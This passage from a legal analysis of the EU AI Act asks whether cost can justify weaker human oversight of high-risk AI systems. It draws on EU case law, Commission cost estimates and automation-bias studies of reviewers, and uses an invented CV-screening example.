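| Full review | 20,000 | €80,000 | 400 | €200 |
| Step from partial to full | 15,000 more | €60,000 more | 160 more | €375 |

Suppose a wrongful rejection does €300 worth of harm. Partial review achieves 240 of the 400 corrections for a quarter of the cost of full review. Moving from partial to full review would cost another €60,000 and prevent only €48,000 of harm, so the cost-benefit test requires only partial review, even though full review costs an average of €200 per correction. A gross disproportion test with a factor of 3 requires full review, because it allows costs of up to €900 per correction. If the harm is worth €400, both tests require full review.

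| Value of one wrongful rejection | Cost-benefit test | Gross disproportion test, factor 3 | Feasibility test |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | No second review | Partial review | At least full review |
| €100 | Partial review | Partial review | At least full review |
| €300 | Partial review | Full review | At least full review |
| €400 | Full review | Full review | At least full review |

Under the cost-benefit test, full review becomes compulsory once the value exceeds €375. With a factor of 3, it becomes compulsory above €125. The two tests therefore give different results for full review only when the value is between €125 and €375, and for partial review only when it is between about €28 and €83. At any other value, the choice of test does not change how many files must be read.

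The value itself is hard to estimate. Suppose one in 20 wrongly rejected applicants would have got the job, and missing out on it costs each of them €6,000 before they find another. The average harm per wrongly rejected applicant is then €300. If the true rate is one in 15, the average harm is €400, and the result of the cost-benefit test is reversed. An employer is unlikely to know which rate is right, because it never interviewed these people. Neither estimate includes the harm of discrimination, and whether anyone may put a price on that is a separate legal question.

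The result is just as sensitive to the other assumptions. If a review takes 4 minutes instead of 6, moving to full review costs €250 per correction. If recruiters catch two-thirds of the errors instead of half, it costs about €281. Either change would make full review compulsory under the cost-benefit test if a correction is valued at €300. An employer that wants to avoid the expense could slightly adjust any of several estimates, and each adjustment would look harmless by itself.

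British practice partly addresses this by varying the assumptions and checking whether the result changes. HSE points out that some estimates may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. A company that exceeds the permitted ratio by less than this factor has not made a compelling case for leaving the measure out, unless its estimates were already cautious. In the example, if a correction is worth €100 and the permitted ratio is 3, the limit is €300 per correction. Full review costs €375, which exceeds the limit by only a quarter. That is too little to excuse the employer, because the uncertainty in its figures is far larger. It would have to produce better evidence or pay for the review.

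The feasibility test avoids these arguments, but it sets no stopping point, even at full review. Full review still leaves 400 errors, and a third reader could look for them. If that reader also caught half, the 200 extra corrections would cost €78,400, or €392 each. A fourth reader would find 100 more at €776 each. Later readers would probably catch a smaller share, since they would be looking for mistakes that other recruiters had already missed, but the test would still require them as long as they found any.

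### What the calculation cannot excuse

If an error is valued at €50, the cost-benefit test does not require any second review. The provider still could not design a system whose rejections nobody ever examines, because the duty of effective oversight in Article 14(1) does not depend on how much an error costs.

The same applies to the gross disproportion test, even though it is stricter. If effective oversight of this system means correcting at least 300 of the 800 errors, partial review, which corrects 240, is inadequate whatever factor the provider uses. If 200 corrections are enough, partial review is adequate, and the tests can help decide whether the provider should go further.

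Göhsl's and Teichmann's proposals are at least partly compatible with such a minimum. Both would keep some systems off the market because of their remaining risk, but both concern a system's total risk. A tool could have an acceptable overall error rate and still breach Article 14 because its overseers are unable to recognise the errors it makes.

Totals can also hide who is harmed. In the example, partial review skips the 15,000 rejections the system was most certain about, 320 of which are errors. If the system confidently misjudges foreign degrees, many of the 320 wrongly rejected applicants may have foreign degrees, and no recruiter will see their applications. The calculation counts these errors like any others, although together they may amount to discrimination.

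An authority should therefore ask about cheaper alternatives before accepting that full review is too expensive. ONR expects companies to consider partial or different measures when the complete one is not reasonably practicable. Here, recruiters could read a random 1,000 of the 15,000 remaining files for €4,000. They would correct only about 11 errors, at the same €375 per correction as full review. But if most of those 11 applicants had foreign degrees, the provider could fix the fault in the model and prevent many of the other errors.

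## Do fundamental rights and EU case law limit the cost argument?

Fundamental rights and EU case law limit the cost argument, most clearly where a missing safeguard leads to discrimination. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that saving money cannot by itself justify unequal treatment. On health and safety, the EU courts rank protection above economic interests, but they have not decided whether a company must ignore cost when it chooses its precautions. These judgments concern other laws, and mostly states and public authorities, so a lawyer can apply them to Article 14 of the AI Act only by analogy.

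### Workplace safety and "reasonably practicable"

The European Court of Justice came closest to the question in *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), a dispute about British workplace law. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to protect their workers "in every aspect related to the work". Britain imposed this duty only "so far as is reasonably practicable", the phrase behind the gross disproportion test. The Commission objected that British employers could take the cost of prevention into account, citing the statement in the directive's preamble that safety at work "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". The United Kingdom replied that an employer escaped liability only if the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and that its courts disregarded the employer's own financial position.

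The Court dismissed the case without deciding whether employers may take cost into account. The Commission mainly wanted employers to be liable for every accident, regardless of fault, but the Court found no such rule in the directive. On the extent of the safety duty, the Court held only that the Commission had not proved its case. The Commission had called the duty absolute, but it also conceded that employers need not remove every risk and may take no measures against very small ones. The Court therefore could not tell what the duty required or how the British clause fell short of it.

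The judgment does not establish that a cost test is lawful, since it found only a failure to prove that the British clause was unlawful. ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers’ health and safety* (2007), a news item from the European trade unions' research institute, therefore goes too far in reading it as accepting that financial considerations can limit the duty. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, complained of the ruling's "more than usually Delphic obscurity".

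Advocate General Mengozzi did address cost in the non-binding opinion he gave the Court before it ruled. McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, quotes Mengozzi's view that the proper test is whether it is "technically feasible" to eliminate or reduce a risk. Mengozzi considered cost-benefit analysis impermissible even if it rarely favoured the employer, because EU safety law appeared to put the individual worker before financial enterprise. He still advised the Court to dismiss the case because he rejected liability without fault. McDonald, a barrister, expected the Court to accept Mengozzi's view of cost if the Commission ever built a case on it.

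Mengozzi's opinion is useful to an authority because the AI Act uses almost the same words as the opinion. Article 9(5) requires design measures "in as far as technically feasible", and Mengozzi treated technical feasibility as the opposite of a cost test. But he was interpreting a directive that imposed a duty to "ensure" safety and did not contain the Article 9(5) phrase. Article 14 also requires measures to be "appropriate and proportionate", which gives a company a clearer argument than the directive did.

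The judgment also shows the risk of relying on drafting history. During the negotiations on the directive, the British and Irish delegations asked for the words "reasonably practicable", and the other governments refused. The Commission saw the refusal as proof that employers were liable without fault. The Court disagreed because the delegations had proposed the words to solve a particular problem in common-law countries, where courts would read an absolute duty literally. Lawyers should be equally careful about drawing conclusions from phrases that Parliament proposed for the AI Act and the negotiators left out.

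### Health before economic interests

The Court of First Instance, a lower EU court now called the General Court, stated the priority of health more firmly in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002). The Commission had ordered member states to withdraw marketing authorisations for appetite suppressants used to treat obesity, and the manufacturers sued. The court held that the protection of public health "must unquestionably take precedence over economic considerations". Authorities may consider only health when they grant, renew or withdraw an authorisation, so a manufacturer's lost sales do not count.

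The manufacturers still won, because the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal. Even with that power, it would have lacked the new scientific data needed to justify changing its earlier assessment. An authority therefore cannot justify a burden merely by invoking health. The court also accepted that how much harm an authority may tolerate from a drug depends on the drug's benefits. This supports treating an AI system's benefit to patients differently from its supplier's profit.

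The ruling gives less guidance on how much a company must spend. It concerned whether a drug could stay on the market, under legislation that allowed the authorities to consider only quality, safety and efficacy, whereas the AI Act also aims to support innovation. Even if health takes precedence over profit when the two conflict, it does not follow that every tiny improvement in safety justifies any expense. The court did not have to consider whether a manufacturer whose product was already acceptably safe must pay for a further improvement.

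### Budgets and discrimination

The case law on discrimination deals with money much more directly. Most of it concerns indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer or a state can justify such a rule if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Court has rejected saving money as such an aim in several cases:

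- The European Court of Justice's *Hill and Stapleton v Revenue Commissioners* (1998) involved two Irish civil servants in a job-sharing scheme, where pay increments depended on the time actually worked. As Soakell (2021) reports, the Court held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more.
- In *Jorgensen v Foreningen Speciallaeger and another*, decided in 2000, a Danish rheumatologist challenged a rule that would have capped the fees of her practice if she sold it. The Court held that budgetary considerations could not in themselves justify sex discrimination.
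- In a case about part-time work for older employees, the European Court of Justice (2003) accepted that budgets may influence how much social protection a state offers. They still cannot justify discriminating against one sex.
- The European Court of Justice's *O'Brien v Ministry of Justice* (2012) concerned a British barrister who had also sat as a part-time judge, paid by the day. The ministry refused him the pension that full-time judges received. The Court left it to the British courts to decide whether objective reasons justified the difference, but a summary of *O’Brien v Ministry of Justice* records its statement that "budgetary considerations cannot justify discrimination".

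The Court of Justice has explained that if budgetary concerns could justify discrimination, the scope of equal treatment would vary over time and from place to place with the state of public finances. The same reasoning applies to a CV-screening tool. If an employer's budget could justify discriminatory rejections, applicants would have less protection at a struggling company than at a profitable one.

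The word "solely" in *Hill* leaves employers some room to cite cost. According to Soakell, England's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that an employer's need to balance its books can potentially justify indirect discrimination, but that saving money alone cannot. Connie Cliff, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the distinction as one between "absence of means" and reliance solely on cost. This distinction is fragile because many companies could present a decision to save money as a need to live within their means. The ruling does not bind the EU courts.

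EU equality law also contains an express limit based on the employer's burden. An opinion at the European Court of Justice quotes Article 5 of Directive 2000/78, which requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for people with disabilities unless this would impose a "disproportionate burden". For example, an employer that uses automated voice interviews may have to offer an applicant with a speech impairment a conversation with a recruiter. If it refuses, it can argue that the burden is disproportionate. A law can therefore protect a right and still limit the cost to employers, but in this directive the legislator wrote that limit into the duty, and Article 14 of the AI Act contains no comparable clause.

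### Staffing a human review

The judgment most relevant to human oversight is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which concerns airline passenger data. Under an EU directive, airlines send this data to a national unit, which automatically compares it with police databases and with set criteria for terrorism and serious crime. A member of staff must review each match before the unit passes it on. The European Court of Justice noted that at least five out of six people identified by the automated comparison in 2018 and 2019 were found on review to have been wrongly matched.

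The Court upheld the directive, but only because, as FRA's *CJEU Case C-817/19*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, records, it could interpret the directive consistently with the Charter of Fundamental Rights. That interpretation puts considerable weight on human review. According to the European Court of Justice, the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on how well the review works. The judgment also sets out what this means in practice:

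- Reviewers need clear and objective criteria for checking whether a match is correct and whether the automated process discriminates.
- The unit must not pass on a match if the review reveals no reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.
- Where the reviewer and the machine disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's result.
- The unit must have the staff and equipment it needs for the review.

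The last requirement counts against an organisation that wants to use a system but says it cannot afford to supervise it. The Court treated adequate resources as something the state must provide, and did not suggest that a unit with too few reviewers could pass on unchecked matches. The logical response to a shortage of reviewers would be to process fewer matches.

The Court also found that the directive's reference to "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria without human intervention. If such a system were opaque, a reviewer might be unable to understand why it had flagged a passenger, and the review could become pointless. The AI Act does not ban self-learning systems in general, so this prohibition does not carry over to it. But the reasoning behind the prohibition supports the view that a person who cannot understand an output is not overseeing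 it effectively, even if the organisation pays for more hours of review.

The directive expressly required a human review of every match, whereas Article 14 lets a provider choose between forms of oversight. Under the directive, nobody had to decide whether to leave the review out, and the Court did not compare its cost with its benefit. The case also differs because it concerned systematic state surveillance of air passengers. The analogy is most convincing for a system that makes so many mistakes that only a human check could make its use acceptable. It is weaker for a second or third check on a system that one person already supervises well.

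### Can a right have a price?

Some critics reject any comparison of a safeguard's cost with its benefit. In an article about the British workplace case, ETUI-REHS objected that even asking whether an employer may omit an overly expensive measure assumes that human life has a price, above which it is no longer worth protecting. By the same reasoning, a company overseeing an AI system could not justify disregarding an applicant's rights by showing that the recruiter's time would have cost more than the applicant lost.

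This objection can be based on Article 52(1) of the Charter. Under that article, a limitation on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve the general interest or the rights and freedoms of others. A company's wish to spend less does not obviously meet these conditions. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the European Court of Justice added that legislation interfering with privacy needs clear rules and minimum safeguards, especially where the processing is automated. An unwritten permission to reduce oversight until it fits the budget would meet neither requirement.

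But Article 52(1) of the Charter is a test for laws and official acts, so it does not directly govern a provider's decision to leave out a warning display. Article 14 of the AI Act also differs from the passenger data directive in that it adds protection and does not itself authorise an intrusion. The Charter therefore mainly affects how a court should interpret Article 14. Where the wording allows two readings, the court has a reason to prefer the one that protects people's rights.

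Companies also have a Charter right, the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), which the Court of Justice has used to protect them from expensive duties. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian court was asked to order an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for illegally shared music. The Court of Justice held that EU law ruled out such an order, partly because the provider would have had to install a complicated, costly and permanent system at its own expense.

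*UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014) shows how far this protection extends. An Austrian court had ordered an internet provider to block a website that offered pirated films, without telling it how. The Court of Justice allowed such orders, though it accepted that compliance might be expensive and disrupt the company's organisation. The provider could choose the measures best suited to its resources and abilities, and did not have to make "unbearable sacrifices". But the measures had to at least make the films difficult to access and seriously discourage users from trying.

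This is close to the reading of Article 14 under which the required level of oversight is set first and the provider may then choose the cheapest way to reach it. The comparison is limited because the blocking order protected copyright, and a court may well accept less business freedom where health or equality is at stake. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court held that public authorities may restrict the freedom to conduct a business in many ways in the public interest. A company that relies on Article 16 of the Charter would probably have to show far more than lower profits.

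Companies can also reply that every safeguard leaves some risk. In the British case, even the Commission did not ask for a risk-free workplace. In the earlier CV-screening example, even a fourth reader would have missed some wrongful rejections. Anyone who thinks cost can never matter has to explain why the employer may ever stop adding readers.

This reply rebuts the claim that rights require unlimited precautions, but it does not justify stopping once a company's costs exceed its own estimate of the harm. A court can accept that oversight will always miss some errors and still require a minimum level of oversight, regardless of who pays for it. The two sides disagree mainly about measures beyond that level, and none of the judgments settles whether cost can justify leaving those measures out.

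### Physical harm and discrimination

The law treats the harm that remains after precautions differently depending on its kind. It usually accepts some risk to physical safety, so a remaining risk of injury does not by itself make a product or workplace unlawful. A medicine may stay on the market despite its side effects, and a scan-reading system may be lawful although it misses some tumours. Engineers and doctors can often estimate how likely an injury is and how serious it would be, though the estimates may be poor and Mengozzi would not have let employers weigh them against money.

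Discrimination is different because the remaining harm may itself be unlawful. In the earlier example of partial review, nobody reads the files of 320 wrongly rejected applicants. Suppose most of them belong to an ethnic minority that makes up a tenth of all applicants. The cost-benefit test could let the employer leave those files unread, but under equality law the employer would need a legitimate reason for the disadvantage, and the cost of removing that disadvantage is not enough.

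However, equality law requires the employer to end the unlawful disadvantage, not to review every file. The provider might achieve this more cheaply and reliably by correcting the model. Cost can still influence the choice between remedies that work and, as with other risks, how extensively a company searches for unknown discrimination, but it does not excuse leaving known discrimination in place.

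The discrimination cases also do not cover every unfair result. If the 320 errors were spread randomly, the rejected applicants would lose just as much but probably could not show that the tool disadvantaged a protected group. They would have to rely on the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight, where the role of cost is less certain.

Some systems raise both safety and discrimination issues. Software that examines photographs of moles might detect skin cancer well on average but miss far more cases in patients with dark skin. The average could make the physical risk look acceptable, but these patients would still receive a worse service because of their skin colour. A hospital could not answer their complaint by explaining that photographs of dark skin were expensive to collect.

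### Public bodies and companies

Public bodies face stricter limits in some respects. The Charter binds member states directly when they implement EU law, so a welfare office that uses a high-risk system to assess claims must respect it in each decision. Charter rights usually bind companies through legislation such as the equality directives, although the Court has sometimes applied the ban on discrimination directly between private parties. A welfare office also does not run a business, so it can hardly rely on the freedom to conduct one under Article 16.

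A public body may have a better moral argument about cost than a private company. A public hospital that pays a second radiologist to check scans may have less money for treating patients, whereas a software supplier may only have less to distribute to its shareholders. Such competing needs can matter when an authority decides whether to add a further check to oversight that is already effective, but they are not a defence to discrimination. The defendants in *Hill* and *O'Brien* were public employers with limited budgets, and the Court gave them no special exemption.

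The freedom to set spending priorities belongs mainly to the legislator. Thompsons' *Kruger v Kreis Krankenhaus Ebersberg*, a British law firm's note on a case against a German hospital, explains that the German government could rely on social policy to justify treating people in "minor employment" differently in social security, but that an employer could not necessarily use the same justification for its pay practices. A welfare office that runs an AI system is in a similar position to the hospital. Parliament can decide how much money the office receives, but the office cannot use a small budget to justify an exception that Article 14 does not contain.

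## What does additional oversight cost, and how much risk does it remove?

Nobody has reliable figures for the cost of a single oversight measure under the AI Act. The estimate behind the Commission's proposal was €7,764 a year for human oversight of an average AI system, which pays for about four hours of one person's time a week. The benefit is just as uncertain. In experiments, reviewers often accept wrong outputs, and extra readers, explanations or training help only if they supply something the reviewer lacked. A company that wants to leave out a measure because of its cost needs evidence about its own system and staff.

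### The estimate behind the Commission's proposal

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated what the planned rules would cost in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The team, from the research institute CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, did the study for the Commission. They finished in April 2021, the month the Commission presented its proposal, and worked from the requirements in its 2020 White Paper. They were therefore forecasting the cost of a duty whose wording had not yet been negotiated.

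They used the Standard Cost Model, in which analysts list the tasks that a rule creates, estimate the minutes each task takes and multiply them by an hourly wage. For human oversight, they arrived at the following costs:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated staff | A tenth of an experienced data scientist's post | €6,400 a year |
| Software | Additional programs, for example to detect anomalies | €500 |
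| Staff time | 27 hours at €32 for hiring, software upgrades and training | €864 |
| Total | | €7,764 |

Oversight costs about 4.6% of the value of an average AI system, which is assumed to be €170,000 in the model. All five requirements in the study, which also include data quality and record-keeping, together cost €29,277 a year, or 17% of that value.

Renda and colleagues checked their assumptions with companies in a workshop and a questionnaire, but they described the oversight figure as especially uncertain. They did not know how many existing systems lacked sufficient oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, or whether providers would have to redesign their systems. The total excludes the cost of any redesign and of outside legal advice, for which they found fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour. It also excludes most one-off costs, which they considered almost futile to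 estimate while the requirements were still vague.

The result depends largely on the staffing assumption. At the study's hourly wage, a tenth of a post is about 200 hours a year. If a system produces 20,000 results a year, that leaves 36 seconds for each. A data scientist could use the time to watch error rates and investigate anomalies, but nobody could review every result properly. Even the partial review in the invented CV-screening example cost €20,000. The estimate therefore suits a system that someone monitors from a distance, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of individual review, which rises with every decision.

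### Disputed totals and newer figures

The public argument about these numbers concerned the cost of the whole Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) identified two errors in that calculation. The think tank had applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk, and had ignored what companies already did voluntarily. CEPS accepted that the real costs could be higher or lower than its own estimate.

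The second error also matters when a company defends leaving out a single measure. An employer that already pays someone to monitor its CV-screening tool cannot count that salary as a cost of additional oversight. Renda and colleagues expected such existing practice to reduce the cost of the five requirements from €29,277 to €18,629 per system by 2025.

The Omnibus produced newer figures but no new estimate for human oversight. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, used the 2021 totals to estimate that complying without harmonised standards would cost 34% more, or an additional €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU. The 34% comes from a survey of companies in the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing for the Act. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, about 13% by 50–80%, and about 27%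 by 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure.

That average depends heavily on how companies that gave no figure are counted. The 34% can be reproduced exactly by using the midpoint of each range, treating "more than 80%" as 80%, and counting those companies as expecting no increase. Without them, the average would be about 57%. The totals also omit most of the cost of oversight, because in 2021 the Commission classed it as an operating expense for the system's users and added up only providers' costs.

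In the same document, the European Commission estimated that the Act's general duty to ensure AI literacy among staff costs each company up to €1,000 a year, beyond the training it provides anyway. That duty covers general knowledge of AI, so training someone to find errors in a particular medical device may well cost more.

Other recent sources show that companies are worried, but do not establish the cost of oversight or of a specific measure such as a better warning display. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, and lists high compliance costs and scarce resources among the recurring themes. A related policy brief, *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, calls human oversight "a recurring concern". The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article calling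 for more time, puts the initial cost for a firm with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. These amounts are for complying with the whole Act, and the €31 billion in the headline is close to the total that CEPS had rejected four years earlier.

### One-off and recurring costs

Totals like these also don't separate one-off design costs from recurring wages. Suppose a supplier spends €100,000 on a display that alerts recruiters to doubtful rankings. If it sells the tool to 200 employers, it has to recover €500 from each. If each employer instead gives one recruiter an extra hour a day to check rankings, that costs each about €7,000 a year at the study's wage of €32 an hour, or €1.4 million a year in total.

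A measure can therefore look expensive to the provider and still be by far the cheapest way to protect applicants. But a hospital that builds software for its own use has no other customers to share the design cost, and for a few hundred scans a year it may be cheaper to pay a radiologist for more reading time. Providers also have to pay for design again when an update changes the system so much that the display no longer works, so a provider that releases a new model every few months should not present design as a one-time cost.

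### What an overseer needs

Cost figures are of little use until someone knows what the money buys. Sterz and colleagues offer a way to find out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the reduction of risk as the purpose of oversight and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. Two of their four conditions are causal power (the overseer can change what happens) and epistemic access (the overseer knows enough to do so sensibly). A recruiter whose objections nobody reads has only the appearance of causal power, but epistemic access does not require understanding every detail of the system. The overseer also needs:

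- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a task so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A hiring manager who must find the strongest candidate and also guard against unfairness may face a conflict between the two.

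Sterz and colleagues consider oversight effective only if all four conditions are met. Buying an explanation tool, for example, does nothing for applicants if the recruiter is not allowed to depart from the ranking. A company should therefore find out which condition its overseers fail to meet before it compares prices.

The following table uses their analysis to match some common measures with the conditions each could improve. The last column adds the main type of cost.

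| Measure | Conditions it could improve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or override function | Causal power | Design |
| Explanations of outputs | Epistemic access | Design, plus time to read them |
| Selecting doubtful cases for review | Epistemic access | Design and testing |
| More time for each case | Epistemic access, sometimes causal power | Wages |
| More varied work and better job design | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions | Wages and reorganisation |
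| Training | Potentially all four | Wages and course fees |
| Separating oversight from conflicting duties | Fitting intentions | Wages |

Some improvements cost almost nothing. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override the system may accept an output they know is wrong. An employer could require a short reason for accepting a doubtful ranking as well as for rejecting it, so that accepting is no longer easier.

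The four conditions do not set a minimum level of effectiveness, and the paper leaves open how effective oversight of a given system must be. The paper can be used to show that a proposed measure addresses the wrong problem, but finding out how many errors the right measure would catch requires a test.

### Do reviewers catch wrong outputs?

Reviewers catch some errors, but how many varies widely with their experience and the information they have. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans using suggestions supposedly from AI software. The researchers supplied wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 scans in the main part of the experiment. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right, but in only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures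 were 82% and 46%.

Experience made a large difference, but even specialists misread more than half of the scans for which the software gave a false suggestion. A hospital that saves money by giving the task to a junior doctor would still formally have a human reviewer, but might lose more than half of the protection. The experiment was small and the software was fictitious, so these percentages do not predict the error rate in any particular clinic.

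Hiring is harder to oversee because a single decision may not look wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how simulated AI recommendations affected 528 people's choices between job candidates. Without a recommendation, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different ethnic groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants followed them in up to 90% of cases.

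The researchers had matched the CVs for quality, so the bias was visible only in the pattern of recommendations, not in any individual application. Giving participants ten more minutes for each CV would probably have added little. An employer could look for such a pattern by comparing how often the tool recommends candidates from different groups, if the law allows the employer to use the necessary data. That would improve epistemic access more than a second look at each file, and would probably cost less.

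There is also encouraging evidence from real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at an American hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect. A tool showed them a risk score for each case, and some scores were wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They could compare the score with the content of the call and other information about the family, which a reviewer who sees only the machine's output cannot do.

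### What do a second reader, time, explanations and training add?

The best evidence on second readers comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women. In one group, AI software sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each of the highest-risk scans, and one read each of the others. In this group, 1.55 women in 1,000 developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the group with two readers and no AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the arrangement with AI was not worse by the trial's standard. An earlier analysis found that it reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

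A hospital with comparable software and patients could use this result to defend a single reading of low-risk scans, but not to conclude that second readers are useless whenever AI is involved. The trial compared two complete ways of screening and did not measure how many of the software's errors a second radiologist would have caught. It also kept the second reader for the highest-risk scans.

The value of a second reviewer depends heavily on whether they judge independently. Suppose a system produces 100 wrong results and the first reviewer finds 50. A second reviewer who examines the remaining 50 and also finds half would catch another 25. But if they see the first reviewer's approval and accept it without checking in four out of five cases, they examine only 10 of those errors and catch 5. If the second review costs €5,000, each additional correction then costs €1,000 instead of €200.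 Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second would be a much better investment than adding a third reviewer.

More time and better explanations can fail for a similar reason, because people may use both to confirm the machine's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who decided how to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, using advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice with an explanation straight away. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants liked the most effective ones least.

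Deciding about a meal is very different from diagnosing cancer, and the obstacles reduced overreliance without removing it. Even so, the experiment weakens a provider's case for offering an explanation tool as a complete substitute for review time. It also supports letting people form their own view before they see the machine's output, which is an inexpensive measure.

The content of training may matter more than the number of hours. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people get better at finding errors if they encounter system failures during training, but also report that the benefits of training are inconsistent across studies. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants who first took a short test of their unconscious associations were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. This effect is useful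 for a cheap measure, but far too small to cancel a strong bias in the recommendations.

Renda and colleagues budgeted eight hours of staff time for training. A company could spend those hours on a presentation about automation bias, which would satisfy a checklist, or on practice cases that contain planted errors. Both cost the same in wages, but only the practice cases also test whether the overseers are ready for the job.

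### What may a company conclude from weak results?

If a measure is expensive and removes hardly any risk, a company has a good reason to leave it out. This holds even under a gross disproportion test, where the cost must far exceed the benefit, because even ten times the value of a tiny risk reduction is still small.

A finding that a safeguard has no benefit has to concern that particular safeguard. A hospital cannot cite an experiment with job applications to show that its radiologists would gain nothing from a better display. The hospital also has to distinguish a measure that does not work from one it has introduced badly. If second readers agree with everything because they have ten seconds for each scan, the test shows only that ten seconds are not enough.

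A company that replaces an expensive measure with a cheaper one needs positive evidence that the substitute works, and small tests provide little. Suppose a provider plants 100 errors under each of two arrangements, and reviewers find 60 both times. At the usual 95% confidence level, one arrangement could still be almost 14 percentage points better than the other. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 65%, the provider would need roughly 1,500 planted errors for each arrangement. If it cannot run a test that large, it should state how much worse the cheaper measure might be and decide whether patients or applicants could reasonably bear that loss.

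The test should also include correct outputs, to show how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. Some respondents to the consultation that Renda and colleagues analysed feared that human intervention would make results less accurate, and research gives this concern some support. A reviewer who corrects 30 errors but overturns 40 correct decisions increases the total number of errors by ten. The provider then has a reason to change the reviewer's task, for instance by limiting it to doubtful cases or by supplying better information.

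Article 14(1) requires effective human oversight, even if a company argues that people are too unreliable as overseers to justify spending much on them. Some critics of human oversight offer support for that argument. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, for example, proposes relying mainly on liability, so that companies that break the law must know what data went into their systems and how to retrain them. That may be good advice to a legislator, but a provider cannot choose to rely on liability instead of the oversight that the Act requires.

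The argument also reaches the opposite of the right conclusion. If tests show that nobody can recognise a system's serious errors in time, the provider has evidence that its oversight is ineffective and must redesign the system, narrow its use or keep it off the market. The critics' demand for proof that people can oversee a system, which Sterz and colleagues trace to Ben Green, also makes it harder to use a badly supervised one.

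Companies that cite poor results also warrant suspicion because they control much of what produces those results, including the reviewers' workload, the order in which information appears and how hard it is to disagree with the machine. A company could create bad conditions, measure a low rate of detected errors and use it to justify even less oversight. An authority should therefore ask to see the test conditions as well as the outcome, and give little weight to a failure that the company could have avoided at modest cost.

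## Do small size, staff shortages or time pressure excuse an organisation?

Small size, staff shortages and time pressure do not excuse an organisation from human oversight under the AI Act. Small providers get lighter paperwork and deployers may organise their own staff, but the level of oversight a system needs stays the same. An organisation with too few people can hire, work more slowly, use the system for fewer tasks or stop using it. Limited capacity still has some legal relevance, because it affects which measures suit a deployer and how much time a regulator may allow for improvements.

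### Relief for small providers

Every provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing and record-keeping. Article 17(2) lets a provider scale these to the size of its organisation but not lower the level of protection. For example, the founder of a six-person start-up can approve design changes that a large company would send to a committee, but the start-up must still test whether recruiters notice its CV-screening tool's errors. The 2024 Act already contained this rule, and the Omnibus added that it applies "in particular" to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps.

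An SME has fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets. A small mid-cap is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 employees, according to law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. The Act now defines both terms, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

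Article 63 offers further relief, but only for quality management. Before the Omnibus, it let microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, simplify how they met parts of the quality management rules. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 63*, extends this to all SMEs that have no partner or linked enterprises. A start-up controlled by a large group therefore cannot use it. The Commission must issue guidelines on which parts a company may simplify, without lowering the level of protection. Paragraph 2 lists Article 14, on human oversight, among the provisions that still apply in full.

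The Omnibus contains other help for smaller firms, none of which changes the oversight duty:

| Relief | Who benefits | Effect on human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management in proportion to size, Article 17(2) | All providers, particularly SMEs and small mid-caps | Simpler procedures, same level of protection |
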